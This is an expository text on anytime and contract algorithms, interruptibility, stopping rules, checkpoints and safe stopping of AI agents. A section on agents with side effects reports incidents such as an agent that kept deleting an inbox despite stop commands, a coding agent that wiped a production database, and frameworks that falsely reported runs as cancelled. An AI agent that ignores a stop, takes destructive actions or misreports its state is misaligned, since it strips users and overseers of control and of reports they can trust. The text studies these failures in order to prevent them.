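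Li, Branke and Doan (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization*, guard against poor early forecasts in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions over successive generations. Their program fits a weighted mix of four curve shapes and compares the predicted gain from the next generation with its cost. On problems with a single objective, it never stops in the first 50 generations, and after that it stops only if the predicted gain has failed to exceed the cost five times in a row. In one of their runs, a long plateau ended with a sharp improvement around generation 26, and the forecasts adapted quickly but only after the improvement.

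Such a warm-up can use more computation than is worth spending on the whole task. On problems with two variables, 50 generations require 300 evaluations of candidate solutions, while the best stopping point, chosen in hindsight, came after about 50 evaluations on average. A rough profile would be more useful here because it is available before the run begins. A user could use the profile to set the first time limit, then revise it once the run has produced enough data for a forecast.

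Svegliato's and Li's programs use their forecasts to decide when to stop. A program could instead display the forecast, for example that the next ten minutes will probably shorten the tour by 1%, and let the user decide. This would be impractical for a robot that has a second to choose its path, but a planner whose program runs for an hour has time to read a forecast and change the limit.

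## What should a tool return when it is interrupted?

When a user stops a run, the program may return a usable answer at once, take half a minute to respond, or leave a half-written file behind. Programmers have to decide which it will do in the program's specification, because a program that hasn't kept an answer ready can't produce one when interrupted.

### Abandon, suspend or accept

Zilberstein's three reasons for interrupting a program correspond to three requests: abandon the run, suspend it and resume later, or accept the current answer as good enough. A program that plans delivery routes might handle these requests as follows.

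| Request | The program returns | It keeps | It releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Confirmation that it has stopped | A record of anything it changed outside its own memory | Processor time, memory, locked files and any other programs it started |
| Suspend | Confirmation that it has paused | The best route and the working data it needs to continue | Processor time, and memory if it saves the data to disk |
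| Accept | The best route and a measure of its quality | The route | Everything else, once the user has the route |

A plain stop button doesn't indicate which of these the user wants. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions for the software that lets a language model run commands and change files. One is whether a stop arrives as a keystroke, which carries no reason, or as a structured message that identifies who sent it. The message could also state what the user wants done. Without that information, a program may throw away an answer that the user wanted to accept.

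Users of AI agents often also ask the agent to carry on with different instructions. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is changing a program's interface when the user asks it to leave the interface alone. The agent has to abandon the old plan so that it has no further effect, but keep what it has read of the code, which is still useful.

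### From the stop signal to the answer

A program that is interrupted before it finds an answer has none to return. *Triangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) compared anytime search algorithms and scored each one zero on any problem it hadn't yet solved. The paper's own algorithm, triangle search, did best on most of the benchmarks. But on a puzzle that involves sorting a stack of 50 pancakes by flipping part of it, at least one version of an older algorithm, ARA*, solved every problem before triangle search had solved any. Someone who expected to stop early would have done better with ARA* there.

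The program should return the best answer it has found, which may not be the latest. Beam search, for example, keeps only a fixed number of promising positions at each depth, and Lemons and colleagues note that keeping more of them sometimes produces a worse solution. A program that repeats the search, keeping more positions each time, should therefore store its best solution and replace it only with a better one.

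Returning the best answer found so far works only if the program can tell which of two answers is better. It doesn't need to know how far either is from the optimum, so a program that plans delivery routes can just compare their lengths. A program that proposes diagnoses may have no measure as reliable as length. Suppose its scoring method picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time. If it holds an answer of quality 0.8 and then generates one of quality 0.7, it will switch to the worse one in 40% of cases. Running longer then lowers the expected quality to 0.76, and the user can't tell this from the score.

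The delay between the signal and the answer depends mainly on how often the program checks for the signal. Tour improvement can check after every exchange of legs, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. Language models are harder to stop promptly. Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia cancelled 18 requests on vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server. The recipients still got 170 tokens (words or parts of words) from the cancelled requests, because that text was already on its way. In another test, when the server was partway through processing a long prompt, the replacement request had to wait 3.21 seconds.

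A program can shorten the delay by keeping its best answer where the user can read it without waiting for the current step to finish. Some designs instead allow a short grace period to let the program finish a better answer. Because the user may read the stored answer at any time, it must always be complete. Tour improvement removes two legs before it reconnects the pieces, so a copy taken between those operations isn't a tour. Programmers usually avoid this by building the new tour in separate memory, then replacing the old tour and its length in one operation. Work that continues after the stop also mustn't overwrite the answer. The system that Zhang and colleagues built numbers each version of a task and rejects any output from an old version.

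To resume a suspended run without repeating work, a program needs the partial results that led to its best answer, as well as the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues stopped old work sooner and reused what was still valid. This cut the wait for the first output after a change of instructions by a median of 17%, compared with cancelling the request and starting again.

A language model may still make poor use of the work it has kept. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave six models tasks on test websites and added a requirement about 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Newer models may do better. The comparison runs did not include the added requirement, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from adapting to the change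 and how much from the tasks themselves.

### ARA*: a quick path, then repairs

ARA* (Anytime Repairing A*) returns a first path early, reuses its earlier work to improve that path, and gives a limit on how much worse the current path can be than the best one. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003) developed it for robots that must start moving before they can work out an optimal route.

ARA* builds on A*, which gives each position s on a map the score f(s) = g(s) + h(s). The term g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to s, and h(s) is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal that never exceeds the true cost. A* repeatedly expands the position with the lowest score, updating the costs of the neighbouring positions. ARA* uses f(s) = g(s) + εh(s), with ε greater than 1. This makes the search favour positions that seem close to the goal, so it usually gets there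 after far fewer expansions. The path it finds may not be the cheapest, but it costs at most ε times as much as the cheapest. If ε is 2.5 and the best path is 100 metres long, ARA* will return a path of at most 250 metres.

ARA* then lowers ε and searches again, keeping the costs it has found. In each search it expands a position at most once. If it later finds a lower-cost path to that position, it puts the position on a list for the next search. The next search starts from this list and from the positions still waiting for expansion, so it repairs only what the new costs affect.

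In a small grid example, successive searches with ε at 2.5, 1.5 and 1 expand 13, 1 and 9 cells, a total of 23. Running A* from scratch at each setting would take 48 expansions. Searching directly for the optimal path would take 20, so the two early answers add only three expansions.

After each search ARA* publishes its path with a bound, ε′, which is often tighter than ε:

ε′ = min(ε, g(goal) / L)

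L is the lowest value of g(s) + h(s), with h(s) not multiplied by ε, among the positions still waiting for expansion or on the list. Any path with a lower cost than the current one would have to pass through one of these positions, so its cost can't be less than L. If the current path has a cost of 120 and L is 100, that cost is at most 1.2 times the optimum, even if ε was 2.5.

Likhachev and colleagues tested ARA* on an outdoor robot that had to plan its position, direction and speed across a site about 90 metres square. An optimal plan took 11.2 seconds to compute, while ARA* produced its first plan in 0.56 seconds. After 25 seconds, a robot that had waited for the optimal plan was still near the start, while the robot running ARA* had travelled much further and its plan had become optimal. The program searched backwards from the destination, so its earlier work remained valid as the robot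 moved.

The anytime property added little computation time in a test with a simulated robot arm, where ARA* took 5.5 minutes to reach a provably optimal path and A* took 5.3.

A stored path can become useless if the map changes, for example when the robot discovers a fence. *Anytime Search in Dynamic Graphs* (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2008) therefore extends the method so that it improves the path while time allows and repairs it when the map changes.

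### Using a bound to decide when to stop

Solvers for scheduling and routing problems report a similar figure, the optimality gap. It is the difference between the cost of the best solution found and a proven lower bound on the cost of any solution, usually given as a percentage of the best solution's cost. Suppose a firm's best delivery plan costs €10,400 and the solver has proved that no plan can cost less than €10,000. The gap is €400, or 3.8%, so further computation can't save more than €400. If another hour's delay would cost the firm €500, the dispatcher can tell without a performance profile that it is better to stop now.

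A large gap is much less informative. In another test with the robot arm, ARA* had a path of cost 200 and a bound of 3.92 after half an hour, which proves only that the best path costs at least 51. The path might have been optimal, or it might have had nearly four times the optimal cost. The gap is only an upper limit on the improvement that more computation could bring, so a user with a large gap still needs a profile or a forecast to predict the actual improvement.

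Seeing the solution's cost and the lower bound separately also helps, because the gap narrows when either moves. If the bound has risen for twenty minutes while the plan has stayed the same, the extra time has only improved the guarantee, which may not matter to a dispatcher who just needs to send out the vans. The plan could still improve later, though, as long as the gap is open.

### When a pipeline stops halfway

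Programs that work in stages often have no answer until the last stage. Zilberstein describes a speech recogniser that first classifies the speaker by gender and accent, then suggests sentences that match the sound, and finally picks the one that makes most linguistic sense. If someone stops it after the first stage, it has classified the speaker but has not recognised any words. Similarly, a user who stops his automated repair system three seconds into a ten-second run can be left with a diagnosis of quality 0.95 but no treatment plan.

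The program can solve this problem by interleaving the stages, working on each in short turns. With the example's figures, Zilberstein's formula allots 0.46 + t/3 seconds to diagnosis out of a total of t. The program can therefore spend the first 0.7 seconds on diagnosis alone, then two seconds on treatment for every one on diagnosis. This keeps the division of time very close to the best one at every moment. A user who stops after three seconds gets a diagnosis of quality 0.77 and a treatment plan of quality 0.54. If nobody interrupts, the program still divides its ten seconds in the best way, so being interruptible adds only the time needed to switch between stages.

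This works only if the treatment planner can use a better diagnosis without starting again. If the diagnosis changes from a flat battery to a broken alternator, half a plan for replacing the battery is useless. The program then has to make a new plan, and it should keep the last complete plan, labelled with the diagnosis it was based on, until the new one is ready. It can do this by running the whole pipeline repeatedly, with a longer time allowance each time, which makes any sequence of stages interruptible but takes more computing time.

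### When the program has already acted

Zilberstein's method for combining algorithms assumes that they have no side effects, meaning that they compute a result and change nothing else. AI agents that edit files, make purchases and send email break this assumption, so stopping one can leave a task half done. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the hotel booking goes through and the flight booking doesn't, the traveller has paid for a room but has no flight to get there.

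An interruption can come too late or have no effect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported failures of chatbots and agents. In one, an agent began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. In another, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, which gave its user almost no time to react. Because the collection includes only reported cases, it shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

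Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stopping functions of six widely used frameworks for building agents. Khan's standard has four parts:

- No action that needs approval happens while the run is waiting for a decision.
- An action that the user rejects never happens.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat an action.
- Once the user has seen that a run has stopped, it has no further effects.

None of the six frameworks met the whole standard. An action could still take effect in all six after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five can pause an action for approval, but all five let a parallel action go ahead during the pause. The Python and JavaScript versions of one framework, LangGraph, repeated an action when a paused run resumed.

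Khan used small test programs without a language model, so the failures came from the frameworks. The tests show that these failures can happen, but they may be uncommon in practice. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models Khan tested made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem with parallel actions.

Joshi found a similar fault in his own agent software. When he interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported it as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three trials. This false report is worse than a slow stop because a user who believes it may run the command again.

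### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state, and rollback means returning to it and undoing later changes. Rollback works well for files if the program copies each one before changing it, but it works badly for outside services. Restoring an agent's memory to the moment before it sent an email doesn't unsend the email, and the agent may send it again because it has no record of the first one.

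Atomix, the system Mohammadi and colleagues built, therefore treats actions differently depending on whether it can undo or postpone them. It makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately because it can cancel them, although the hotel may charge a fee. It postpones the confirmation email until the whole booking is complete. If the task fails, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that keeps local changes reversible and holds back outside effects until it has checked the whole task.

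Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery in a simulated shop where tool calls failed at a 30% rate. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects. A simpler method that restores checkpoints completed 16, and most other methods completed no more than two. Atomix therefore had no measurable advantage over restoring checkpoints for ordinary faults, but it is more useful for actions that nobody can undo. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

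What the program should undo also depends on the request. A traveller who abandons the booking wants every reservation cancelled. One who suspends it wants to keep the reservations and needs to know when they expire. One who accepts the current result may be happy with a flight and a hotel but no car, so the program should send a confirmation listing only those two. A system that treats every stop as a failure would cancel reservations the traveller wanted to keep.

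A program can also stop so suddenly that it can't tell whether its last action succeeded. Joshi's remedy is to log each action before it starts, and each result before the user sees it. If the log contains a hotel booking with no result, the program marks it "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Someone can then check with the hotel before booking a second room.

Few agent systems have any of these mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversal in its definition of interruptibility, along with pausing, redirecting and stopping. It makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

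The law is vaguer. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI governance instruments, including the Act, and found that none fully specifies what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume. If a booking agent halts after booking the hotel but before booking the flight, the traveller is unlikely to consider that a safe state.

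## How can a contract algorithm be made interruptible, and what does that cost?

A program can run a contract algorithm repeatedly, with a larger time allowance each time, and keep the result of the longest run it has finished. When the user stops the program, it returns that result. This works for any contract algorithm, because the program only has to set the time allowance, regardless of how the algorithm works. However, it wastes computing time, because each longer run makes the earlier ones obsolete and the run in progress when the user stops the program yields no result.

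Programmers often choose the allowances by judgement. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, mention a method for approximate probability calculations that limits how many variables it considers together. A looser limit gives a better answer but takes longer, so the method's designers proposed running it repeatedly, loosening the limit each time. Russell and Zilberstein (1991) suggested a general rule of doubling the allowance with each run.

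### The cost of doubling

Consecutive runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes end at minutes 1, 3, 7 and 15. A user who stops the program just before minute 15 gets the result of the four-minute run, although a user who knew the deadline in advance could have started a single run of almost 15 minutes. The program has taken almost 3.75 times as long as it needed for that result.

The acceleration ratio is the worst such figure over all possible stopping times. Let X be a schedule of runs, T the moment at which the user stops the program, and ℓ(X,T) the length of the longest run finished by then. The acceleration ratio is

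acc(X) = sup_T T / ℓ(X,T)

where the supremum, sup, is the smallest number that T / ℓ(X,T) never exceeds. The definition counts only stops after the first run has finished, since before that there is nothing to return. If a schedule has a ratio of 4, a computer four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

The worst moment to stop is just before a run ends, because the program has used the time but doesn't yet have the result. With doubling, the run of 2^k minutes ends at minute 2^(k+1) − 1, and the longest run finished before it took 2^(k−1) minutes. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run is then 4 − 1/2^(k−1), which is 3.75 for the eight-minute run and approaches 4 as the runs get longer. Just after a run ends, the ratio is slightly under 2.

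Other growth factors do worse. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a ratio that approaches

a² / (a − 1) = 4 + (a − 2)² / (a − 1)

The last term is zero when a = 2 and positive otherwise. Growth factors of 1.5 and 3 both give a ratio of 4.5. With slow growth, the program spends too much time on runs that it soon replaces, and with fast growth, the user waits too long for the next result. Lengthening each run by a fixed amount is worse still. If the runs last 1, 2, 3 minutes and so on, the twentieth ends at minute 210. Just before then, the user has only the result of the 19-minute run, which gives a ratio of about 11.

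Few users stop at the worst moment. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) calculates the average ratio for stops that are equally likely at any time. With doubling, the ratio climbs steadily from 2 to 4 during each run, so it averages 3. The paper also proves that the schedule with the best worst case doesn't have the best average. By its formula, a growth factor of 2.41 lowers the average to 2.91 and raises the worst case to 4.12, so the choice between the two growth factors makes little difference.

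### Why no schedule does better than four

In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) showed how to sequence the runs optimally. Their result implies that no schedule on one processor has a ratio below 4. Bernstein and colleagues later gave a proof for any number of processors, which is short for one processor.

Let S_k be the time at which run k ends, so that run k takes S_k − S_(k−1). Each run should be longer than the last, since a shorter one would add nothing. Suppose a schedule has a ratio of r. Just before run k+1 ends, the longest finished run is run k, so

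S_(k+1) ≤ r (S_k − S_(k−1))

Now let g_k = S_(k+1) / S_k, the factor by which the total time grows with each run. Dividing both sides by S_k gives

g_k ≤ r (1 − 1/g_(k−1))

If g_k were at least g_(k−1), r would have to be at least g²/(g − 1), where g = g_(k−1). This expression, from the previous section, is never below 4. So if r is less than 4, the growth factor must fall with every run. It can't level off, because the value it approached would also require r to be at least 4. It must therefore eventually drop below 1, which would mean that a run ended before the one preceding it.

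For example, if r = 3.9 and the initial growth factor is 3, the next factors can be at most 2.6, 2.4 and 2.28, and the sixteenth is below 1. A program can therefore keep the ratio under 4 for a while, but not indefinitely. Doubling keeps the ratio below 3.75 for the first 15 minutes.

Similar mathematics applies to a robot looking for an object in a long corridor without knowing which way it lies. The robot has to walk a little way in one direction, turn back, go further in the other direction, and keep alternating, going further each time. Bernstein and colleagues note that a schedule with ratio r corresponds to a search that takes at most 1 + 2r times as long as walking straight to the object. The best possible guarantee is nine times as long.

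### What a factor of four does to quality

Most users care about answer quality, and the same factor in time can reduce quality by a lot or a little. Suppose a contract of t minutes gives an answer of quality Q(t) = 1 − e^(−0.2t). The table shows the worst times to stop when each contract is twice as long as the last.

| Stop just before minute | Longest finished run (minutes) | Ratio | Quality returned | Quality of one contract for the whole time |
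|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 31 | 8 | 3.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 63 | 16 | 3.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The ratio keeps rising, but the loss of quality is greatest at around 7 to 15 minutes and then shrinks. A quarter of the time gives a much worse answer while the curve is steep, but it is enough after an hour, when the curve is nearly flat.

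In a search where each extra move of lookahead doubles the work, by contrast, having a quarter of the time always reduces the depth by two moves, whether the program has a second or an hour. The worst case is an algorithm that needs ten minutes to produce anything useful. If run lengths double from one minute, the first useful run is the 16-minute one, which ends at minute 31. A user who stops at minute 30 gets nothing useful, although that was enough time for three ten-minute runs.

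These figures assume that every run starts from scratch. If the eight-minute run could reuse everything from the four-minute run, it would need only four more minutes and would end at minute 8. The ratio would then never exceed 2, and smaller steps would bring it closer to 1. Bernstein and colleagues leave such algorithms out of their analysis but mention that some exist. The path planner ARA* avoids much of the repeated work by keeping its earlier results when it searches again. The factor of four therefore applies when a programmer knows nothing about the algorithm, and a method designed for one algorithm can need much less extra time.

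Their model also assumes that each run takes exactly the time it is given, but a search with a depth setting, such as RTA*, meets its time limit only approximately. If a run ends early, the program can start the next one immediately, but the user can't predict exactly when results will arrive.

### More processors, more problems

With several processors, some runs can finish while longer ones are still going. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio with m processors is

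(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

which is 4 for one processor and about 2.60 for two. The schedule that achieves it gives runs to the processors in turn and makes each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before. With two processors, the factor is √3, or about 1.73. One processor does runs of 1, 3 and 9 minutes, which end at minutes 1, 4 and 13. The other does runs of 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6 minutes, which end at about minutes 1.7, 6.9 and 22.5. A user who stops just before minute 13 gets the 5.2-minute result, a ratio of 2.5.

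| Processors | Best ratio | Processor-minutes used per minute of the longest finished run, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 14.0 |

The ratio approaches 1 as the number of processors grows, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the difference between contract and interruptible algorithms matters less on parallel machines. That is true of the waiting time, but the total computation increases, as the last column (the ratio multiplied by the number of processors) shows. Someone who owns idle processors can use them this way at little cost, while someone who rents processors by the minute pays more for a faster response. The comparison also assumes that a single run can't use more than one processor. If it can, the extra processors may help more by speeding up every run.

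A program may also have to work on several problems without knowing which answer the user will want. López-Ortiz and colleagues proved that the best ratio for n problems on m processors is

(n/m) × ((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m)

Earlier work had achieved this ratio, but had shown it was the best only among schedules that take the problems in strict rotation. For two problems on one processor, the ratio is 6.75. If a diagnostic program is working on two patients and a doctor asks about one of them after 27 minutes, the program will have finished a run of at least four minutes for that patient.

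### Known odds and grace periods

The ratio of 4 is a guarantee for a user who knows nothing about the deadline, but a user who knows the odds can do much better on average. Suppose the program has the quality curve used above, and a meeting is equally likely to end after 10 or 30 minutes. The best plan is a 10-minute run followed by a 20-minute run. Its average quality is 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a user who knew which deadline applied. Doubling the run length each time, starting from one minute, gives an average of only 0.67, because the user has the result of a four-minute run at minute 10 and of an eight-minute run at minute 30.

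With more possible deadlines, the program has to choose between a shorter next run, which is more likely to finish, and a longer one, which would give a better answer. Zilberstein and colleagues modelled this choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. The method needs both the performance profile and the distribution of deadlines, and it doesn't yield a simple formula. It maximises the average but guarantees nothing about bad cases; for example, the plan above returns nothing if the meeting breaks up after nine minutes.

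If the user can wait a little after asking for the answer, the algorithm may be able to finish its current run during this grace period. López-Ortiz and colleagues report having found optimal schedules for this case in 2008. A short wait is most useful near the end of a run. If the user of the doubling schedule asks at minute 14.5 and allows one more minute, the eight-minute run finishes and the quality rises from 0.55 to 0.80. At minute 10, the same grace period doesn't help because the run has five minutes left. A fixed one-minute grace period covers an eighth of the eight-minute run but only a thirty-second of the 32-minute run, so it helps less often as the runs get longer. A grace period of 20% of the elapsed time remains useful, and lowers the ratio from 4 to 3.33 if the extra wait doesn't count.

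The user doesn't have to set the grace period in advance. Each contract run has a fixed length, so the program can show when the next result is due and how much longer its run is than the one that produced the current result. The user can then decide whether to wait.

### Aiming a run at a predicted deadline

Users often have an estimate of the deadline, but it may be wrong. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) shows how a program can benefit from a correct estimate while keeping the worst-case ratio at 4. The program stretches or shrinks the doubling schedule so that a run ends exactly at the predicted time. If the prediction is 20 minutes, the last three runs before the deadline take 2.5, 5 and 10 minutes and end at minutes 5, 10 and 20, with shorter runs filling the first 2.5 minutes. If the prediction is right, the user gets the result of a ten-minute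 run, a ratio of 2. Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that no schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 can do better.

A user who accepts a higher worst-case ratio, r, can do better when the prediction is right. The ratio at the predicted time then falls to

(r − √(r² − 4r)) / 2

The program does this by using a larger growth factor, which leaves more of the time for the final run. The results below are for the same quality curve and a prediction of 20 minutes.

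| Worst-case ratio | Growth factor | Ratio if the prediction is right | Quality at minute 20 | Quality just before minute 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1.27 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

Moving from 4 to 4.5 seems worthwhile, since it raises the quality by 0.07 if the prediction is right and lowers it by 0.04 if the user stops a moment early. Moving from 6 to 10 raises the quality by 0.01 in the first case and lowers it by 0.16 in the second.

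All of these schedules have the same weakness, which is that a stop one second before the predicted time misses the longest run. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a safety margin. If the prediction may be wrong by a fraction H in either direction, the program aims the run at the earliest likely stop, (1 − H) times the predicted time. The ratio is then at most

2(1 + H) / (1 − H)

as long as the error stays within H, and at most 4 otherwise. For a prediction of 20 minutes with a possible error of 10%, the program finishes a nine-minute run at minute 18. The user gets a quality of 0.83 for any stop between minutes 18 and 22, so the margin costs 0.03 if the prediction is exactly right and prevents a loss of 0.23 if the stop comes slightly early.

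The formula reaches 4 when H is one third, because the latest likely stop is then twice the earliest. An estimate of "between 40 and 80 minutes" therefore gives no better guarantee than no estimate, although it can still improve the average.

Angelopoulos and Kamali tested the margins in simulations with errors of up to 10%. A 10% margin gave an average ratio of about 2.23, compared with 2.41 for a 5% margin, 2.49 for 20% and 2.85 for 30%. The 10% margin did better than plain doubling at 89% of the stopping times they tried. It can't do better at all of them, because plain doubling sometimes finishes a run just before the stop.

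They also considered users who can only answer yes-or-no questions. One correct answer reduces the ratio from 4 to 2.83, two reduce it to 2.38, and n reduce it to 2^(1 + 1/2^n). A useful question splits a range of stopping times in two, such as "If you stop between minutes 8 and 16, will it be before minute 11?" A single wrong answer can bring the ratio back to 4. A more cautious version tolerates some wrong answers but needs many more questions, so it suits a program that collects many automatic forecasts better than it suits a person.

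### Several possible deadlines

In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, by Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), the prediction is a probability distribution instead of a single time. They kept the worst-case ratio at 4 and measured the average stopping time divided by the average length of the longest finished run. For every distribution, some doubling schedule brings this figure down to at most 4 ln 2 (about 2.77), and for some distributions no schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 does better.

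This follows from averaging over all the doubling schedules whose first run takes between one and two minutes, with the starting lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the user stops at time T, the longest finished run is between T/4 and T/2, and its average over the schedules is T/(4 ln 2), or about 0.36T. This holds for every T, so for any distribution of stopping times, at least one schedule must do at least as well as that average. A program that has no prediction of the stopping time can also choose its starting length at random from the same spread, and its longest finished run will average about 0.36T, provided the user's stopping time doesn't depend on the choice.

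A predicted distribution of stopping times is also less fragile than a single predicted time. For the distribution that is hardest to plan for, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and their co-authors proved that a small error in the probabilities causes only a small loss. With a single predicted time, any schedule that achieves a ratio of 2 when the prediction is correct and 4 in the worst case loses the whole benefit of the prediction if the stop comes slightly early.

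If the user can list k possible deadlines but not their probabilities, the best guaranteed ratio is 2^(2 − 1/k), which is 2.83 for two deadlines and 3.48 for five. Some sets of deadlines allow a lower ratio. For example, if the meeting may end at minute 10 or 30, runs that end at minutes 7.5, 15 and 30 keep the ratio at or below 2.67 at both times.

In that example, no schedule with a worst case of 4 has an average quality above 0.75, while the plan based only on the odds averages 0.92. The user gives up that difference in exchange for protection against a stop at some other time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely such a stop is, which can't be determined from the theory.

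The latest refinement lets users state how much different errors matter. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, again consider only schedules with a worst-case ratio of 4. One of their methods weights each error and picks the schedule whose ratio is closest on average to the ideal value of 2. Another uses the average result over the worst fraction of outcomes, and a cautious user can choose a smaller fraction.

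With errors of up to 20% and weights that fall steadily to zero at the limits, the first method achieved an average ratio of 2.41, compared with 2.50 for the schedule with a full safety margin and about 2.9 for the one aimed exactly at the prediction. For a prediction of 20 minutes, the schedule with the full margin finishes a run at minute 16, and the first method finishes it at about minute 17. If the weights match the real probabilities, there is a 4% chance that the user will stop before the first method finishes that run. The gain over the full margin is small, but it is larger when the estimate is poor. With errors of up to 40%, the first method had a ratio of 2.70 and the full margin had 3.29, which is worse than aiming straight at the prediction.

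### Planning around a rough deadline

All the schedules with a worst case of 4 protect the user against a very early stop, even when the user is almost sure it won't happen. Suppose a dispatcher expects to need the answer between minutes 18 and 22, with the same quality curve as before.

| Plan | Quality for a stop between minutes 18 and 22 | Quality for a stop at minute 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One 18-minute contract | 0.97 | No answer |
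| A 4-minute run, then a 14-minute run | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Doubling, with a run ending at minute 18 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Doubling from one minute | 0.80 | 0.55 |

A single contract for the earliest likely deadline is the best of these plans if an earlier stop is impossible. The two-run plan is a good compromise when an earlier stop is possible but unlikely. It is 0.03 worse than the single contract, but it gives the dispatcher a usable answer from minute 4. Its ratio just before minute 18 is 4.5, slightly above the best possible guarantee. Someone who might need an answer before minute 4 would need a shorter first run.

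The dispatcher needs at least a rough performance profile to choose between these plans. If the algorithm produces nothing useful in under ten minutes, for example, the four-minute run is pointless. Doubling needs no profile, so it is a sensible default for a new algorithm or an unfamiliar problem.

A user who learns more about the deadline while the program is working can also change the plan between runs. Suppose the program has been doubling its run time from one minute and finishes its four-minute run at minute 7, when the user learns that the answer is due at minute 20. The next run would normally take eight minutes and give a quality of 0.80, but a 13-minute run would give 0.93. If the user learns of the deadline a minute later, the eight-minute run has already started, and a contract algorithm can't change its allowance during a run. The program can let that run finish at minute 15,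 but the remaining five minutes are too short to improve on its result. It can instead abandon the run and start a 12-minute one, which gives 0.91. Abandoning the run is better if the new deadline is certain, but the user then has only the four-minute result until minute 20.

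## When is a time limit set in advance as good as control during the run?

A dispatcher who gives a route planner ten minutes is using a fixed allocation, which sets the stopping time before the planner has produced any routes. A monitor decides during the run, so it can stop early if the route is no longer improving and continue if it is still getting shorter. With an accurate model of the planner and of the dispatcher's preferences, a monitor can't do worse on average, because it could always choose ten minutes too. But as Zilberstein noted in 1994, a schedule fixed before the start can be optimal in an entirely deterministic world, because monitoring would provide no new information.

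### Two theorems

Zilberstein's 1996 article contains one theorem about time limits set in advance and another about control during the run. Under the first, a fixed limit is optimal if the performance profile is deterministic, meaning that every run of length t gives the same quality Q(t), and if the user can predict how the worth of an answer changes with time. The utility U(Q(t), t) is then a known function of t before the run begins, so the user can work out in advance where it is highest. Monitoring the run would only show qualities that the user had already calculated.

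The theorem about monitors concerns the rule of stopping as soon as the marginal value of computation turns negative. This rule is optimal if quality is a concave function of time, so that each minute adds less than the one before, and the cost of time is convex, so that each minute costs at least as much as the one before. Under these conditions, once a minute isn't worth its cost, no later minute is. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that looking one step ahead is enough under conditions that extend this reasoning to uncertain progress.

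When both theorems apply, a time limit the user sets in advance stops the run at the same moment a monitor would. In the earlier example, the gain per minute falls to the loss per minute of delay at exactly 2.3 minutes, the best running time, so a monitor would also stop the run then.

The conditions for fixed allocation are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the quality of the final answer varies a lot from problem to problem, but every run gains the same amount in its first minute, the same smaller amount in its second, and so on. The user can't predict how good the answer will be, but the best stopping time is the same for every problem. Uncertainty about quality makes monitoring useful only if the observations could change when the run is stopped.

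### Fast and slow problems

Suppose solution quality after t minutes is 1 − e^(−4t) for half of a firm's problems and 1 − e^(−0.5t) for the other half. Each minute of computation lowers the value of the result by 0.1, and nobody can tell the two kinds of problem apart beforehand. The best fixed limit is then 1.86 minutes.

| | Utility on fast problems | Utility on slow problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
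| Fixed limit of 1.86 minutes | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Ideal stop for each problem (0.92 or 3.22 minutes) | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

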